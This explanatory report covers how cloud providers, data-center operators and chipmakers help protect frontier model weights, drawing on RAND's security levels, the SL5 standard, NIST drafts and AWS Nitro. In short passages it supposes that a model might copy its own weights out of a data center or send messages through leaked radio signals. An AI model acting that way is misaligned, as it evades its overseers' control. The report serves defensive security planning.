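# Security work at cloud providers, data-center operators and chipmakers as protection for frontier AI

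## Who runs the machines that hold a frontier model

A large AI model is stored as a very big file of numbers called weights. Training produces these weights by running the model over enormous amounts of data and adjusting them slightly each time to improve its outputs. The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Cloud partners own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a methodology note from a research group that tracks AI hardware. Part of the work of protecting a frontier model therefore falls to people the lab does not employ, from the engineers who write a chip's firmware to the technicians who replace failed disks.

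### What an attacker could take or break

RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, focused its study of AI security on the weights because they condense nearly everything expensive about a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and anyone reproducing the weights would also need the data and the algorithmic know-how. A thief needs none of this, but does need the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which may be recoverable from the weights file, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words, at 2024 prices. A thief with few chips could run only a few copies of a very large model, a limit a state would not face.

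The stolen copy also runs without the filters that screen requests, the logs that staff review and the power to close an account, because these stay on the lab's servers. Other safeguards, such as refusing to help build a weapon, are trained into the weights, but whoever holds the weights can train them out again, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*. (Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group working on defenses against the most capable states.) A lab also cannot recall a leaked model. RAND already knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day had leaked irreversibly. The defender's main advantage is that the weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, so copying them takes time and leaves traces, whereas a valuable algorithmic secret may be a couple of lines of code.

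An attacker can also do damage without stealing anything. A training run occupies a large cluster for weeks or months, and someone who controls the cluster's power, cooling or network could ruin the run or quietly slow it. Thiergart also worries about tampering with the training data and the model. She argues that sabotage will matter more if China catches up with American labs, because a rival with an equally good model has much more to gain from delaying those labs than from stealing their models. She thinks the delay could be decisive once AI systems do much of the research that produces the next AI systems. Whether it would be depends on how fast such research compounds, and she offered no case of a cluster sabotaged in this way. She also wants security teams to treat the models themselves as possible insider threats that could attack from within and perhaps copy their own weights out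 of the data center.

### From training to a user's question

At the start of training, a model's weights are random numbers in the memory of thousands of accelerators, the specialized chips that do the arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. No single chip has enough memory for a frontier model, so each holds a slice of the weights. At every step, the chips send one another slices of the weights or corrections to them over the cluster's internal network. This traffic can be encrypted, but this does not happen automatically.

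The training software periodically saves a checkpoint by copying the weights from accelerator memory, usually through the server's main memory, to a storage system. This prevents the loss of weeks of work if a machine breaks. A long run leaves many checkpoints, and the late ones are worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model. Researchers then load the weights onto other clusters to refine and test the model. In May 2025, Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware, including laptops, though she expected labs to increasingly confine them to data centers.

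To release a model, the lab sends the weights over long-distance networks to every site that will serve customers, perhaps in a separate version for each kind of chip. Each site keeps them in encrypted storage. When a server starts running the model, it gets the key from a key-management system, decrypts the weights in its main memory and moves them into its accelerators, where they stay for as long as the server is answering questions.

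A user's question arrives encrypted. The lab's software decrypts it, screens it and passes it to one of these servers, where the accelerators repeatedly read weights from their memory to produce each fragment of the answer. The chips need unencrypted weights for this arithmetic, so encryption on the disk and on the wire doesn't protect the weights while they are in use, which on a busy server is all day. Confidential computing, hardware that encrypts and isolates data in use, is an attempt to protect them during this time. Stray copies of the weights can also turn up in backups, on discarded drives, or in the memory snapshots that some systems save after a crash. RAND's list of 38 ways to get at weights includes extra, less secure copies of sensitive data.

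### The layers and their keepers

Everything in that journey rests on a stack of equipment and software, and different companies hold different parts of it.

The chip is the lowest layer. Its maker designs it, writes the firmware that starts it, and normally holds the cryptographic keys used to sign genuine firmware. A component called the root of trust checks that signature before anything else runs, and every later check relies on this first one.

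The chip sits in a server, which also contains a much smaller computer called the baseboard management controller (BMC). Staff can use the BMC to restart the server, change its settings or reinstall its software remotely, even when the server is off. The company that operates the server normally runs the BMC too.

The cloud company sometimes owns the building that houses the server, but often a colocation operator supplies the space, power, cooling and guards for machines that belong to others. Whoever staffs the building decides who can touch the hardware.

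Above the hardware, the cloud company runs the network and the virtualization software, which divides one physical server into several virtual ones for different customers. The virtualization software runs beneath the customer's operating system and can ordinarily read the customer's memory unless special hardware prevents it.

The top layer is the lab's own software, which consists of its operating systems, its user accounts, the programs that load and serve the model, and the rules about what each employee may do.

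An attacker who controls a lower layer can usually get around the protections in higher ones, which is why a malicious change to firmware is so hard to detect from the layers above. Most attacks won't necessarily start in the lower layers, though. An attacker who gets hold of the password of a lab engineer with wide permissions can enter through the top layer, however secure the chips and buildings are. RAND's list of attacks includes many of both kinds, such as stolen credentials and unpatched software as well as break-ins, bribery and compromised suppliers.

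### Who answers for what

Cloud companies call the usual division of security work "shared responsibility." The provider secures the buildings, hardware, network and virtualization layer, while the customer secures whatever it runs on top, including patching its operating systems, deciding who gets an account, and configuring storage so that strangers cannot read it. The customer also decides what to encrypt and who may use the keys, often through the provider's key-management system. This arrangement benefits labs. Few young companies could build guarded data centers of their own, and RAND observes that organizations gain a range of protections simply by using modern platforms and cloud providers.

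Bare metal gives the customer control of more of the stack. The customer rents whole physical servers without the provider's virtualization layer and installs its own operating system directly on the machine. This removes one piece of software through which the provider's staff, or an intruder who had taken over their accounts, could read memory. The provider still controls the building, the network outside the server and, usually, the BMC. It must also remove anything harmful that a customer with such deep access might have left in the firmware before the next customer moves in. If it failed to do so, it would break tenant isolation, the separation between customers of a shared cloud.

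A cloud provider runs more of the system when it sells a lab's model through its own service. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do this, so that their customers can use a model from OpenAI or Anthropic without dealing with the lab's own systems. Epoch AI notes that the lab may lack operational control over the machines involved. These services use a modest share of computing capacity, but that share is a poor measure of exposure to theft, because even a small service needs the entire model and a thief needs only one copy. Epoch AI's high estimate for Microsoft's hosting of OpenAI models is about a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own fleet, and it estimates that such services took roughly a tenth of Anthropic's computing capacity in 2025.

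### Who depends on whom in late 2026

A few very large cloud companies, called hyperscalers, own most of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI counts five (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) and estimates that together they owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Newer companies called neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, mainly rent out AI chips.

OpenAI rents computing capacity mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave and mostly uses Nvidia chips, but its list of suppliers is growing. An analyst at the research firm Bernstein, cited by 杨 (2026) in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*, estimates that the lab's agreements are worth about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, $138 billion with Amazon and at most $22.4 billion with CoreWeave. Dina (2026) reports in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that OpenAI made a deal in November 2026 with TensorWave,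 a neocloud little known outside the industry. TensorWave is due to supply 457 megawatts of capacity built on AMD chips over six years, about a quarter of the roughly 1,900 megawatts that OpenAI's whole fleet drew at the end of 2025.

Anthropic spreads its computing even more widely. Its filings for its 2026 stock-market listing commit it to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It has also agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia-based capacity from SpaceX, which has its own frontier lab, SpaceXAI. The software that distributes Anthropic's work across these clouds handles four families of chip, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

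The number of layers a single supplier provides varies considerably. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which Epoch AI presumes is used wholly or mainly by Anthropic, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. Amazon designed the chips and runs the site, so its staff are responsible for almost everything beneath Anthropic's software. In the SpaceX deal, the chips come from Nvidia and the data centers come from a competitor of Anthropic.

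The contracts also limit what a lab can do if it is unhappy with a provider's security. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic can end its agreements with Google, Amazon or Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. But either side can leave the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027. Anthropic is now planning sites under the name Anthropic Direct, which Forlini describes as essentially setting up its own data centers. Outside partners will still find the land and power and manage the facilities, and Anthropic will lease the equipment.

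Labs with a rich parent can use its hardware, but the parent may also rent capacity to or from other companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, mostly in TPUs of its own design. Google DeepMind can therefore run its models on chips, servers and networks that its parent controls. But Google also rents out a large part of its fleet, some of it to Anthropic, so its infrastructure security staff protect a rival's weights as well as DeepMind's. Meta owns a huge fleet and still rents from Google and CoreWeave. SpaceX rents capacity to Google and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

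A cloud provider may not run all the machines it rents out. Microsoft gets some of its capacity from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers, so a company that signs with Microsoft could end up using a machine that a neocloud runs.

### Five levels of attacker

How much protection these machines need depends on who is likely to attack them. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5). For each class, it defines a security level (SL), which is the protection that would probably stop that class and every weaker one.

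| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; mass attacks with no particular target |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Skilled individuals; capable groups on a low-priority job |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Intelligence agencies, in operations that the top states can mount over 100 times a year |
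| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | Rare state operations, with teams and research tailored to one target |

RAND's security levels first include insiders, people who can attack using access their job gives them, at SL3. RAND's example is a company employee, so it is unclear where a technician at the lab's cloud provider belongs. The levels also measure protection only against theft, because RAND considered sabotage important but outside the scope of its study. A lab could therefore in principle reach SL4 with a cluster that is easy to sabotage.

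In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that some were considerably worse. This was one well-placed person's impression and is now a year and a half old. RAND based its ratings of what each class of attacker can do on interviews with 32 experts. They mostly agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed widely about physical intrusion, compromised suppliers and recruited insiders, where a provider's guards, technicians and purchasing staff matter most.

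## Threat analyses and standards: which protections only a provider or chipmaker can supply

RAND based its security levels on a list of ways someone could steal a model's weights. It collected suggestions from published work and from its 32 interviewees, then looked for a real attack that had used each method. RAND kept a method if it found such an attack, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely, or if several experts testified that it had been used in secret. Under the last rule, RAND included a few advanced methods that only some states use. The final list has 38 "attack vectors" in nine categories.

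RAND then scored how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each vector, from 1 (a chance of up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent), in steps of 20 percentage points. It defined the classes by their resources. An OC4 operation has roughly 100 experienced people, a year and up to $10 million. An OC5 operation has about 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, several years and up to $1 billion. The experts gave estimates, saw the draft scores and debated them in workshops. The final scores only roughly represent the middle of the experts' opinions and aren't true averages, because most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors and some offered ranges or remarks instead of numbers.

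These numbers are judgments about imagined attacks, not counts of real attempts and failures. Public cases could hardly supply such counts, because many of the national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The imagined victim is an average technology company with SL1 defenses, so a lab or a large cloud company with a serious security team should do better. An attack also counts as a success if it only brings the thief one step closer to the weights. At least 18 of the 32 interviewees worked or had worked at a frontier lab. RAND had no separate group for people who run data centers or design chips, although it thanks Phil Venables, a former security chief of Google Cloud.

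### Who can close each route

RAND wrote its recommendations for the labs and did not divide the attack vectors among companies. The vectors can be roughly divided by who controls each layer of the stack.

| RAND's category (number of vectors) | Who can mainly close it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code (4) | Lab, plus provider and chipmaker for their own software | The lab updates its operating systems, but the provider has to fix its virtualization software and the chipmaker its firmware |
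| Compromising credentials (4) | Lab, plus provider for its administrators | Each company manages its own accounts |
| Undermining the access-control system (4) | Whoever built the system, often the provider | Labs often use the provider's login and key-management systems |
| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Lab | The lab configures its storage and decides where copies go |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Lab, plus chipmaker for part of the software | The lab sees the queries, while chipmakers write the drivers and many of the libraries |
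| Reaching isolated networks, leaked signals, wiretaps (3) | Provider and chipmaker | The provider shields the building and its cables, and the chipmaker can encrypt links between chips |
| Physical access (7) | Provider, plus chipmaker for tamper resistance | The provider employs the guards and controls the doors |
| Supply chain (3) | Provider and chipmaker, with the lab acting through contracts | They choose the parts and the factories |
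| Human intelligence, such as bribery (5) | Every employer | Each company vets and watches its own staff |

Providers and chipmakers are mainly responsible for preventing attacks through leaked signals, physical access and the supply chain. These categories contain 13 of the 38 vectors. The lab still has some of the responsibility, because supply-chain attacks include malicious code in packages that its own engineers install, and physical access includes devices that employees take elsewhere.

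RAND's scores suggest that a lab worried about states needs its providers' protection, while one worried mainly about criminals would probably gain more from its own updates and passwords. Even amateurs score 3 for exploiting software that its owner failed to update and 3 for tricking people into granting access. Criminal groups and insiders score 5 for the second of these. A lab can do a lot about both by itself. But nine attack vectors (eight by RAND's own count) score 1 for every attacker up to and including criminals and insiders, and higher for at least the most capable states. Five of the nine depend on buildings and hardware: evading door controls, breaking into secured hardware, armed break-ins, military takeover, and reading data from signals that equipment leaks. For a top-priority state operation, the score for evading door controls rises to 5 and for an armed break-in to 4.

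This pattern has exceptions. Criminals and insiders already score 4 for bribing or extorting staff, compromising services and equipment that the victim uses, and planting a small device on the premises. These attacks can reach a lab through its provider without state backing. They are also in the categories on which RAND's experts disagreed most, so the exact scores deserve little weight.

A provider can do much less to protect a lab's research secrets. RAND has since extended its framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress. These are far harder to contain than weights because they are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Data-center security doesn't prevent a researcher from taking them to a new job.

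RAND used the scores to decide which protections each security level needs, assigning a defense against a particular attack vector to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on it. SL2 requires guards to keep unauthorized people out of the data center and log visitors. SL3 also requires staff to sweep the premises for intruders and hidden devices, and requires monitoring of the full supply chain, including the air conditioners. SL4 adds confidential computing and hardware that limits how fast data can leave the systems holding the weights. SL5 adds supervision of everyone who enters and the use of mathematical proofs to check key hardware components.

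The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for production. They agreed much less about the top levels as a whole. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### Cheaper attackers

The scores are also two and a half years old. RAND marked seven vectors that it thought could change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and the five AI-specific attacks. It did not mark the discovery of new software flaws. Since then, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) has listed attacks on newly found flaws among the things AI makes faster and cheaper. It also reports that attackers now start exploiting a flaw far sooner after its disclosure than they did in 2018.

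Guo and Tomlinson write that AI lowers the barrier to entry for attackers and that AI agents make fully autonomous attacks possible. This weakens RAND's scale, which sorts attackers by headcount and budget. If an agent can do work that used to need a skilled team, amateurs and ordinary criminals move up the scale when they attack software. That applies to virtualization software, management controllers and chip firmware as much as to the lab's own software. AI offers less direct help to someone carrying a device past a guard.

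### Gaps in the usual standards

The usual security standards give providers little guidance specific to AI training. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compares common standards with the needs of a data center that trains frontier models. The standards include ISO 27001, SOC 2 and SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. They were not designed with AI training in mind, but the think tank found that many of their controls still apply and that the standards remain effective for the environments they were designed for.

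Traditional data centers concentrate their defenses where traffic enters and leaves, but in a training cluster, enormous volumes of traffic pass between accelerators inside the building. The network that links the chips has no natural point for inspecting this traffic, and ordinary monitoring tools may be unable to keep up with it. Existing standards also don't adequately cover checkpoints. An intruder who reaches the network of baseboard management controllers (BMCs) and firmware-management tools could spread from there across the whole cluster. Even after detecting an intruder, an operator may hesitate to take machines offline because doing so wastes expensive computing time.

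Until a standard for AI data centers exists, the Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the management network as the data center's most sensitive network, isolating it, and vetting firmware suppliers. On rented machines, most of this work falls to the provider. The foundation's analysis covers only the simplest arrangement, a data center with one owner and one tenant. Frontier labs mostly rent, so their systems are harder to secure because more companies are involved, with more boundaries between them.

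NIST has begun work on its own guidance with a draft analysis by Guo and Tomlinson, SP 800-239, which it published in July 2026 and opened for comment until September 25. Guo and Tomlinson confirm that no established standards or best practices exist specifically for AI data centers, and they rank malicious firmware among the most significant threats. An intruder who takes over a server's baseboard management controller (BMC), or who rents the server as bare metal, may be able to install firmware that survives reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk, and a lab depends on its provider to notice it.

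The draft also describes a three-way "trust dilemma." Users want their data to stay private, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators need to protect the data center from whatever code their customers run. Measures that satisfy one party can conflict with another's needs. For instance, if hardware hides a customer's memory from the operator, the operator presumably finds it harder to spot malicious code there.

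Sabotage could also be hard to recognize, because a training run that goes slightly wrong may have an innocent cause. According to Guo and Tomlinson, many defective chips pass factory testing and occasionally produce wrong results without warning. The operator's hardware staff are best placed to find out whether a defective chip caused the problem.

The draft makes fairly general recommendations, including hardware roots of trust, confidential computing, extensive logging, human approval for critical actions, and "zero trust," which means continually checking every user and device instead of trusting whatever is inside the network. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to a separate project. A lab depends on its provider for most of these.

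### What the SL5 standard demands

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is much more specific. It is a preliminary standard written for the SL5 Task Force, which wants labs to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The March 2026 version contains 43 controls in ten families, written as additions to SP 800-53. It is far from complete, because the task force picked controls that a company has to plan years ahead and left most of the ordinary ones for later.

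The plan starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. Inside it are "weight enclaves," even more isolated areas for the machines that hold the most sensitive models. Only approved and cryptographically signed code may run there, and hardware must limit how much data can leave. Because the weights are so large, this limit would make stealing them slow. A two-terabyte file would take about six months to leave over a one-megabit-per-second link, even if nobody noticed the theft. The limit works only if the enclave's legitimate output is much smaller than the model. RAND's experts had already disagreed about this idea in 2024. Some called it incredibly useful, while others thought it was ineffective and would badly disrupt normal work. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet settled how low the limit should be.

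Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and larger transfers between enclaves must go on encrypted disks. This could rule out training one model across several data centers, which the task force lists as an open problem. The design is meant for a lab that uses its best models mainly to automate its own research. It doesn't cover selling access to those models over the internet, so it wouldn't protect weights that a lab sends to public clouds.

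#### The building

The controls for buildings borrow from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive information. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, even where pipes, cables and air ducts pass through. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. Every entrance has two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind someone else, and alarms cover both the entrances and the inside of the rooms. Guards must respond to an alarm within five or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store the material. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden.

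Some of these requirements deal with leaked signals. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio waves and disturbs the power supply in ways that can reveal what it is processing, so Thiergart and colleagues ask for radio shielding around the rooms and separate power conditioning. They also want shielded racks inside the enclaves that reduce escaping signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. One reason is that an advanced AI model might learn to send messages through such signals. The task force is unsure whether the racks need shielding this strong, and whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. If an enclave needs its own building, a lab could not put one in a colocation site shared with other companies.

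#### The chips

Eleven of the 43 controls concern the accelerators. In an ordinary server, the main processor and its software can read the accelerator's memory, so anyone who controls the server may be able to copy the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to block this access while it works on unencrypted data. The chip receives encrypted data, cuts off the server's access to the relevant memory, and only then decrypts the data. It encrypts the result before restoring access. The accelerator must also encrypt everything it sends to other accelerators, reject firmware that its maker did not sign, and prove to a remote party which software it is running. Its computing cores and memory must resist physical tampering because the data inside them is unencrypted.

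Checking individual programs is not quite enough, because an attacker might combine several approved operations to leak data. The task force sees two possible solutions. The chip's firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, which needs the chipmaker's help. Or the lab could run only large, pre-checked bundles of operations. The second option needs no new hardware, but it makes the lab's software more complicated.

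The task force thinks today's chips are inadequate. For instance, Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on the server's main processor to isolate memory and check code, and commercial confidential-computing products aren't designed to stop physical attacks. It is also unclear whether better chips will be available in time.

#### The staff and suppliers

The standard sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Only people cleared for the highest level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including a supplier's technicians, must have a cleared person beside them, and what they do must be logged. Applicants for the clearance fill in a disclosure form modeled on the US government's, and an investigator interviews them and their references. The company screens cleared people again every 13 months.

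This would be a large change for a provider. Guo and Tomlinson point out that hardware in the biggest AI data centers fails every day, sometimes every hour. The provider would have to either put its own technicians who replace that hardware through the strictest vetting or pay cleared staff to escort them.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that even this would be enough against a determined state, because private companies can't investigate people as thoroughly as governments can. They suggest labs may need classified contracts or new laws. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, goes further in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposing a national program to improve security in hardware, software, facilities and personnel.

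Main suppliers have to pass their security obligations on to subcontractors, and companies should inspect critical parts with X-rays, electrical tests and materials analysis. Each link between sites needs two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Chipmakers must guard against tampering during design and manufacture, since a back door built into the chip would bypass every other protection.

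The standard is a proposal from a private group, and the companies that would have to do much of this work have not publicly committed to it. Chip providers and data-center operators took part in the discussions. The contributors who have agreed to be named include the security chiefs of OpenAI and the neocloud Fluidstack, and Anthropic's deputy security chief. None is a current employee of Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The list is unfinished, and being on it does not imply agreement with the whole document.

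### Why a lab cannot wait

A chip's designers decide early which circuits it will contain, then send the finished design to the factory, a step called tapeout. After that, the maker can still update the firmware, but no update can add a missing encryption circuit or a sensor that detects drilling. The factory also has to build in the secret key that gives each chip its identity. Thiergart and colleagues therefore advise labs to bring their security requirements to chipmakers while the architecture can still change, and to write them into purchase contracts. Before accepting a delivery, a lab should test a sample of the chips to make sure the features work.

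A lab can ask for security features, but the chipmaker decides whether to include them. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that buyers have limited bargaining power because so few companies make AI hardware. A lab that rents accelerators has even less influence because its cloud provider usually buys the hardware. Google and Amazon are a partial exception because they design many of the chips they operate, so their own engineers can decide which features to include in those chips.

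Buildings pose a similar problem. A provider can hire more guards or install better locks in an existing data center, but protecting against leaked signals requires a continuous shielded shell around the machines, with every cable and cooling pipe passing through it in a controlled way. Adding one to a working site would presumably mean shutting down and rebuilding much of it. The task force wants designers to include this protection from the start as far as possible.

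Thiergart and colleagues say such work will take "years" but don't estimate how long each item would take. Their deadline is a target, and no published project plan supports it. However long the work takes, delay is a problem because compute contracts are long. OpenAI's deal with TensorWave, for example, covers six years of capacity and will run well past 2029. If a contract like this leaves out a security feature, the lab may have to go without it for most of the term.

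### A data center for finished models

The SL5 standard mostly concerns training and internal research. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, covers the narrower problem of inference, which means running a trained model to answer questions, without letting the most capable states steal the model or tamper with it. Such a site would divide its systems into strictly separate parts and connect some of them with data diodes, which physically allow data to flow in only one direction. Diodes can't close every path, because the site still has to send answers out. Mathematically checked protocols would control what passes between the parts. The most important components would be purpose-built with as few features as possible, because each extra feature gives an attacker something else to try.

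RAND considers such a site possible today with proven technology. In 2024, it concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that keeping a model available to customers at that level would need more research. The new design's limits help explain the difference. The site would have limited connections, fixed software and very restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects instead of general use. It would not suit an ordinary chatbot service, which needs constant updates and has customers all over the world.

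The claim that it can be built today is based on a design, and RAND recommends that interested organizations now begin detailed engineering and prototypes. Nobody can know how well the parts work together until someone builds one and a skilled team tries to break into it. Much of the engineering would fall to people who design chips, firmware, networks and buildings, and a frontier lab that rents its computing capacity may employ few of them.

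## Job adverts and company documents: what security staff at these firms do

RAND and the SL5 Task Force have set out what cloud companies and chipmakers would have to do to protect model weights. Job adverts from 2026 give a rough idea of what those companies currently pay people to do. An advert describes the work a manager wants done, but it can't show whether the company filled the post or whether the new hire fixed anything. Companies also have a reason to make their jobs sound important, and they rarely name the customers a team serves, so it's hard to tell who works on machines that hold a frontier model. The companies' own security papers give more technical detail, though companies write them partly to reassure buyers.

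### How Amazon keeps its own staff out

Amazon designed its Nitro System to stop the staff who run its virtualization software from reading customers' memory. Every type of virtual server that Amazon's cloud has introduced since early 2018 runs on Nitro, which combines hardware and software. Its three main parts are special cards, a security chip and a hypervisor (the virtualization software). The cards handle networking, storage and control of the server, separately from its main processor and memory. The chip checks the firmware at startup and blocks unauthorized changes to it, which also makes it safer to rent out whole physical servers ("bare metal"). Amazon has reduced the hypervisor to a few functions.

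According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, nobody can log in to a Nitro host, read a virtual server's memory or read a customer's encrypted storage, however senior they are. Staff who need to repair a server must use a limited set of administrative commands, none of which can reach customer data. These limits sometimes prevent Amazon's engineers from investigating a subtle fault on the machine where it happened, so they have to reproduce it with the customer on separate test hardware. AWSInsider (2024) reported Amazon's statement that the protection extends to data that customers send to GPUs and to Amazon's own Trainium chips. The claim matters for frontier weights because Anthropic trains on Trainium.

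Amazon hired the security firm NCC Group to check the design of its Nitro System. In *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, two of the firm's consultants, Redford and Kuan (2023), describe how the administrative commands work. An administrator gets a digital token that is valid only for particular machines and soon expires. Quotas limit how many systems someone could affect by misusing a token. Amazon keeps the rules about who may get which token as code, so colleagues review any change to them. The system logs every request, including those it refuses, and Amazon monitors the log for suspicious patterns. Redford and Kuan examined seven claims about these controls and concluded that Nitro's architecture fully supports all seven. They thought a malicious administrator could do about as much harm as a minor hardware failure.

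Redford and Kuan's review of Nitro is much weaker evidence than a test would be. They interviewed Nitro's engineers and read internal documents, but they didn't try to break in or check the code in detail. They left out the hypervisor, the Nitro cards and their software, and the physical security of the buildings. They explicitly refuse to vouch that the real system matches the design. AWS (2026) nevertheless tells customers in a slide deck that the review affirmed "all Nitro System security claims." AWS also notes in the slides that Amazon has written the limits on staff access into its service terms, so a customer should at least have a legal claim if Amazon breaks them.

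Amazon has since given the hypervisor a small new component that controls all access to virtual servers' memory, according to *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* by Saidi, a vice president at AWS. Saidi says his colleagues have proved mathematically that the component keeps each customer's data private and unaltered. The proofs cover the basic operations of starting, running and shutting down a virtual server, and they assume that the hardware and the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code) work correctly. So far the component runs on servers with Graviton5, one of Amazon's general-purpose processors. These may not include the servers that labs use for training. Amazon plans to let outsiders inspect the code and the proofs.

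If Nitro works as Amazon describes, a thief could not get the weights by bribing an ordinary administrator. The thief would have to corrupt the process by which engineers write, review and sign Nitro's software, or attack the hardware physically. Even criminals can bribe people, so a design that leaves far fewer staff worth bribing could improve security a lot. The engineers behind that improvement build Nitro for millions of customers and may never work on an AI contract.

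### Other security jobs at the clouds

The main tasks in Amazon's *Security Engineer, Platform Security (Firmware, Hardware, Virtualization), AWS Security* include reviewing server designs and attacking the hardware, firmware and virtualization software below the customer's operating system to find flaws. The engineer also helps Amazon launch new products securely. A flaw in these layers could expose a lab's weights, but it would also expose other customers' data, and Amazon presents the job as protection for all its customers.

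Amazon's *Security Engineer, AWS Security* (2026) is a more junior post on a team that secures Nitro and the cloud's networks. The engineer builds automated checks to replace manual security reviews and sometimes writes the fixes. Amazon mentions that generative AI runs on these systems, and its other adverts are hardly more specific than this about AI customers.

The link to protecting frontier AI is much more direct at a neocloud. In its job advert *Security Engineer, Bare Metal* (2026), Fluidstack calls the model weights on its infrastructure the most valuable and most targeted artifacts in technology. The engineer would secure every physical server from purchase to disposal, including deciding who can use the servers' baseboard management controllers (BMCs), how often the BMC passwords change, and how to check that nobody has altered the BMC firmware. The Foundation for American Innovation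 also wants operators to isolate the network of these controllers.

Fluidstack also tells applicants that they will help build its whole security program from scratch. One good engineer could presumably change more there than at Amazon, which already has hundreds of controls. It's also worrying, because Fluidstack expects to hold frontier weights, though recruiters may exaggerate how much work remains.

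CoreWeave, one of OpenAI's main suppliers, advertises a similar but narrower job, *Staff Security Engineer, Firmware Security*. The engineer designs the checks that servers, GPUs and network devices run before they start, and manages firmware across the company's machines. The work includes attestation, in which hardware produces a signed statement of what software it is running. The job protects the layer just above the chip, and most of the work should benefit AI companies of some kind, since CoreWeave mainly rents out AI hardware.

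#### Keys, alarms and insiders

AWS's *Nitro System security in context* explains that customers can control their encryption keys through Amazon's key-management service or keep them in dedicated security hardware. The people who run such a service protect stored weights and backups, but they do so for every customer who uses it. At Fluidstack, the engineer who secures the management controllers also sets up encryption and key management for the company's storage. That engineer is probably closer to a particular lab's weights than the people who run Amazon's service.

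Detection and response staff work on attacks that have already begun. The job in Amazon's *Security Engineer, AWS Security Incident Response* (2026) includes responding to signs of unauthorized access and recommending what to do about it. It mainly protects the accounts and software that customers run on the cloud, so it has little connection to frontier models unless a lab asks this team for help. Monitoring Nitro's administrative commands protects the model weights more directly, because an intruder there would be attacking the layer beneath the lab's own defenses. Redford and Kuan note that Amazon staff regularly test this monitoring with simulated attacks.

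Cloud companies also investigate their own employees. Amazon has advertised for an investigator to search internal and external data for signs that an employee may be a threat, and to write up complex cases. Another Amazon advert is for an engineer to build tools that detect such threats automatically and to work with the company's lawyers on prevention. This work could protect every layer that Amazon's staff can reach. It covers the whole company, so most cases probably have nothing to do with AI. Amazon gives no figures on how many threats it finds.

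### Guarding the building and the machines

Data-center security partly involves controlling physical access. At Amazon's sites, authorized staff must pass a two-factor check at least twice before they reach the data-center floor. Staff escort visitors at all times, and Amazon withdraws an employee's access when the job no longer requires it. Google uses metal detectors, vehicle barriers and laser-based alarms at its own data centers. It also puts some servers in data centers that belong to other companies.

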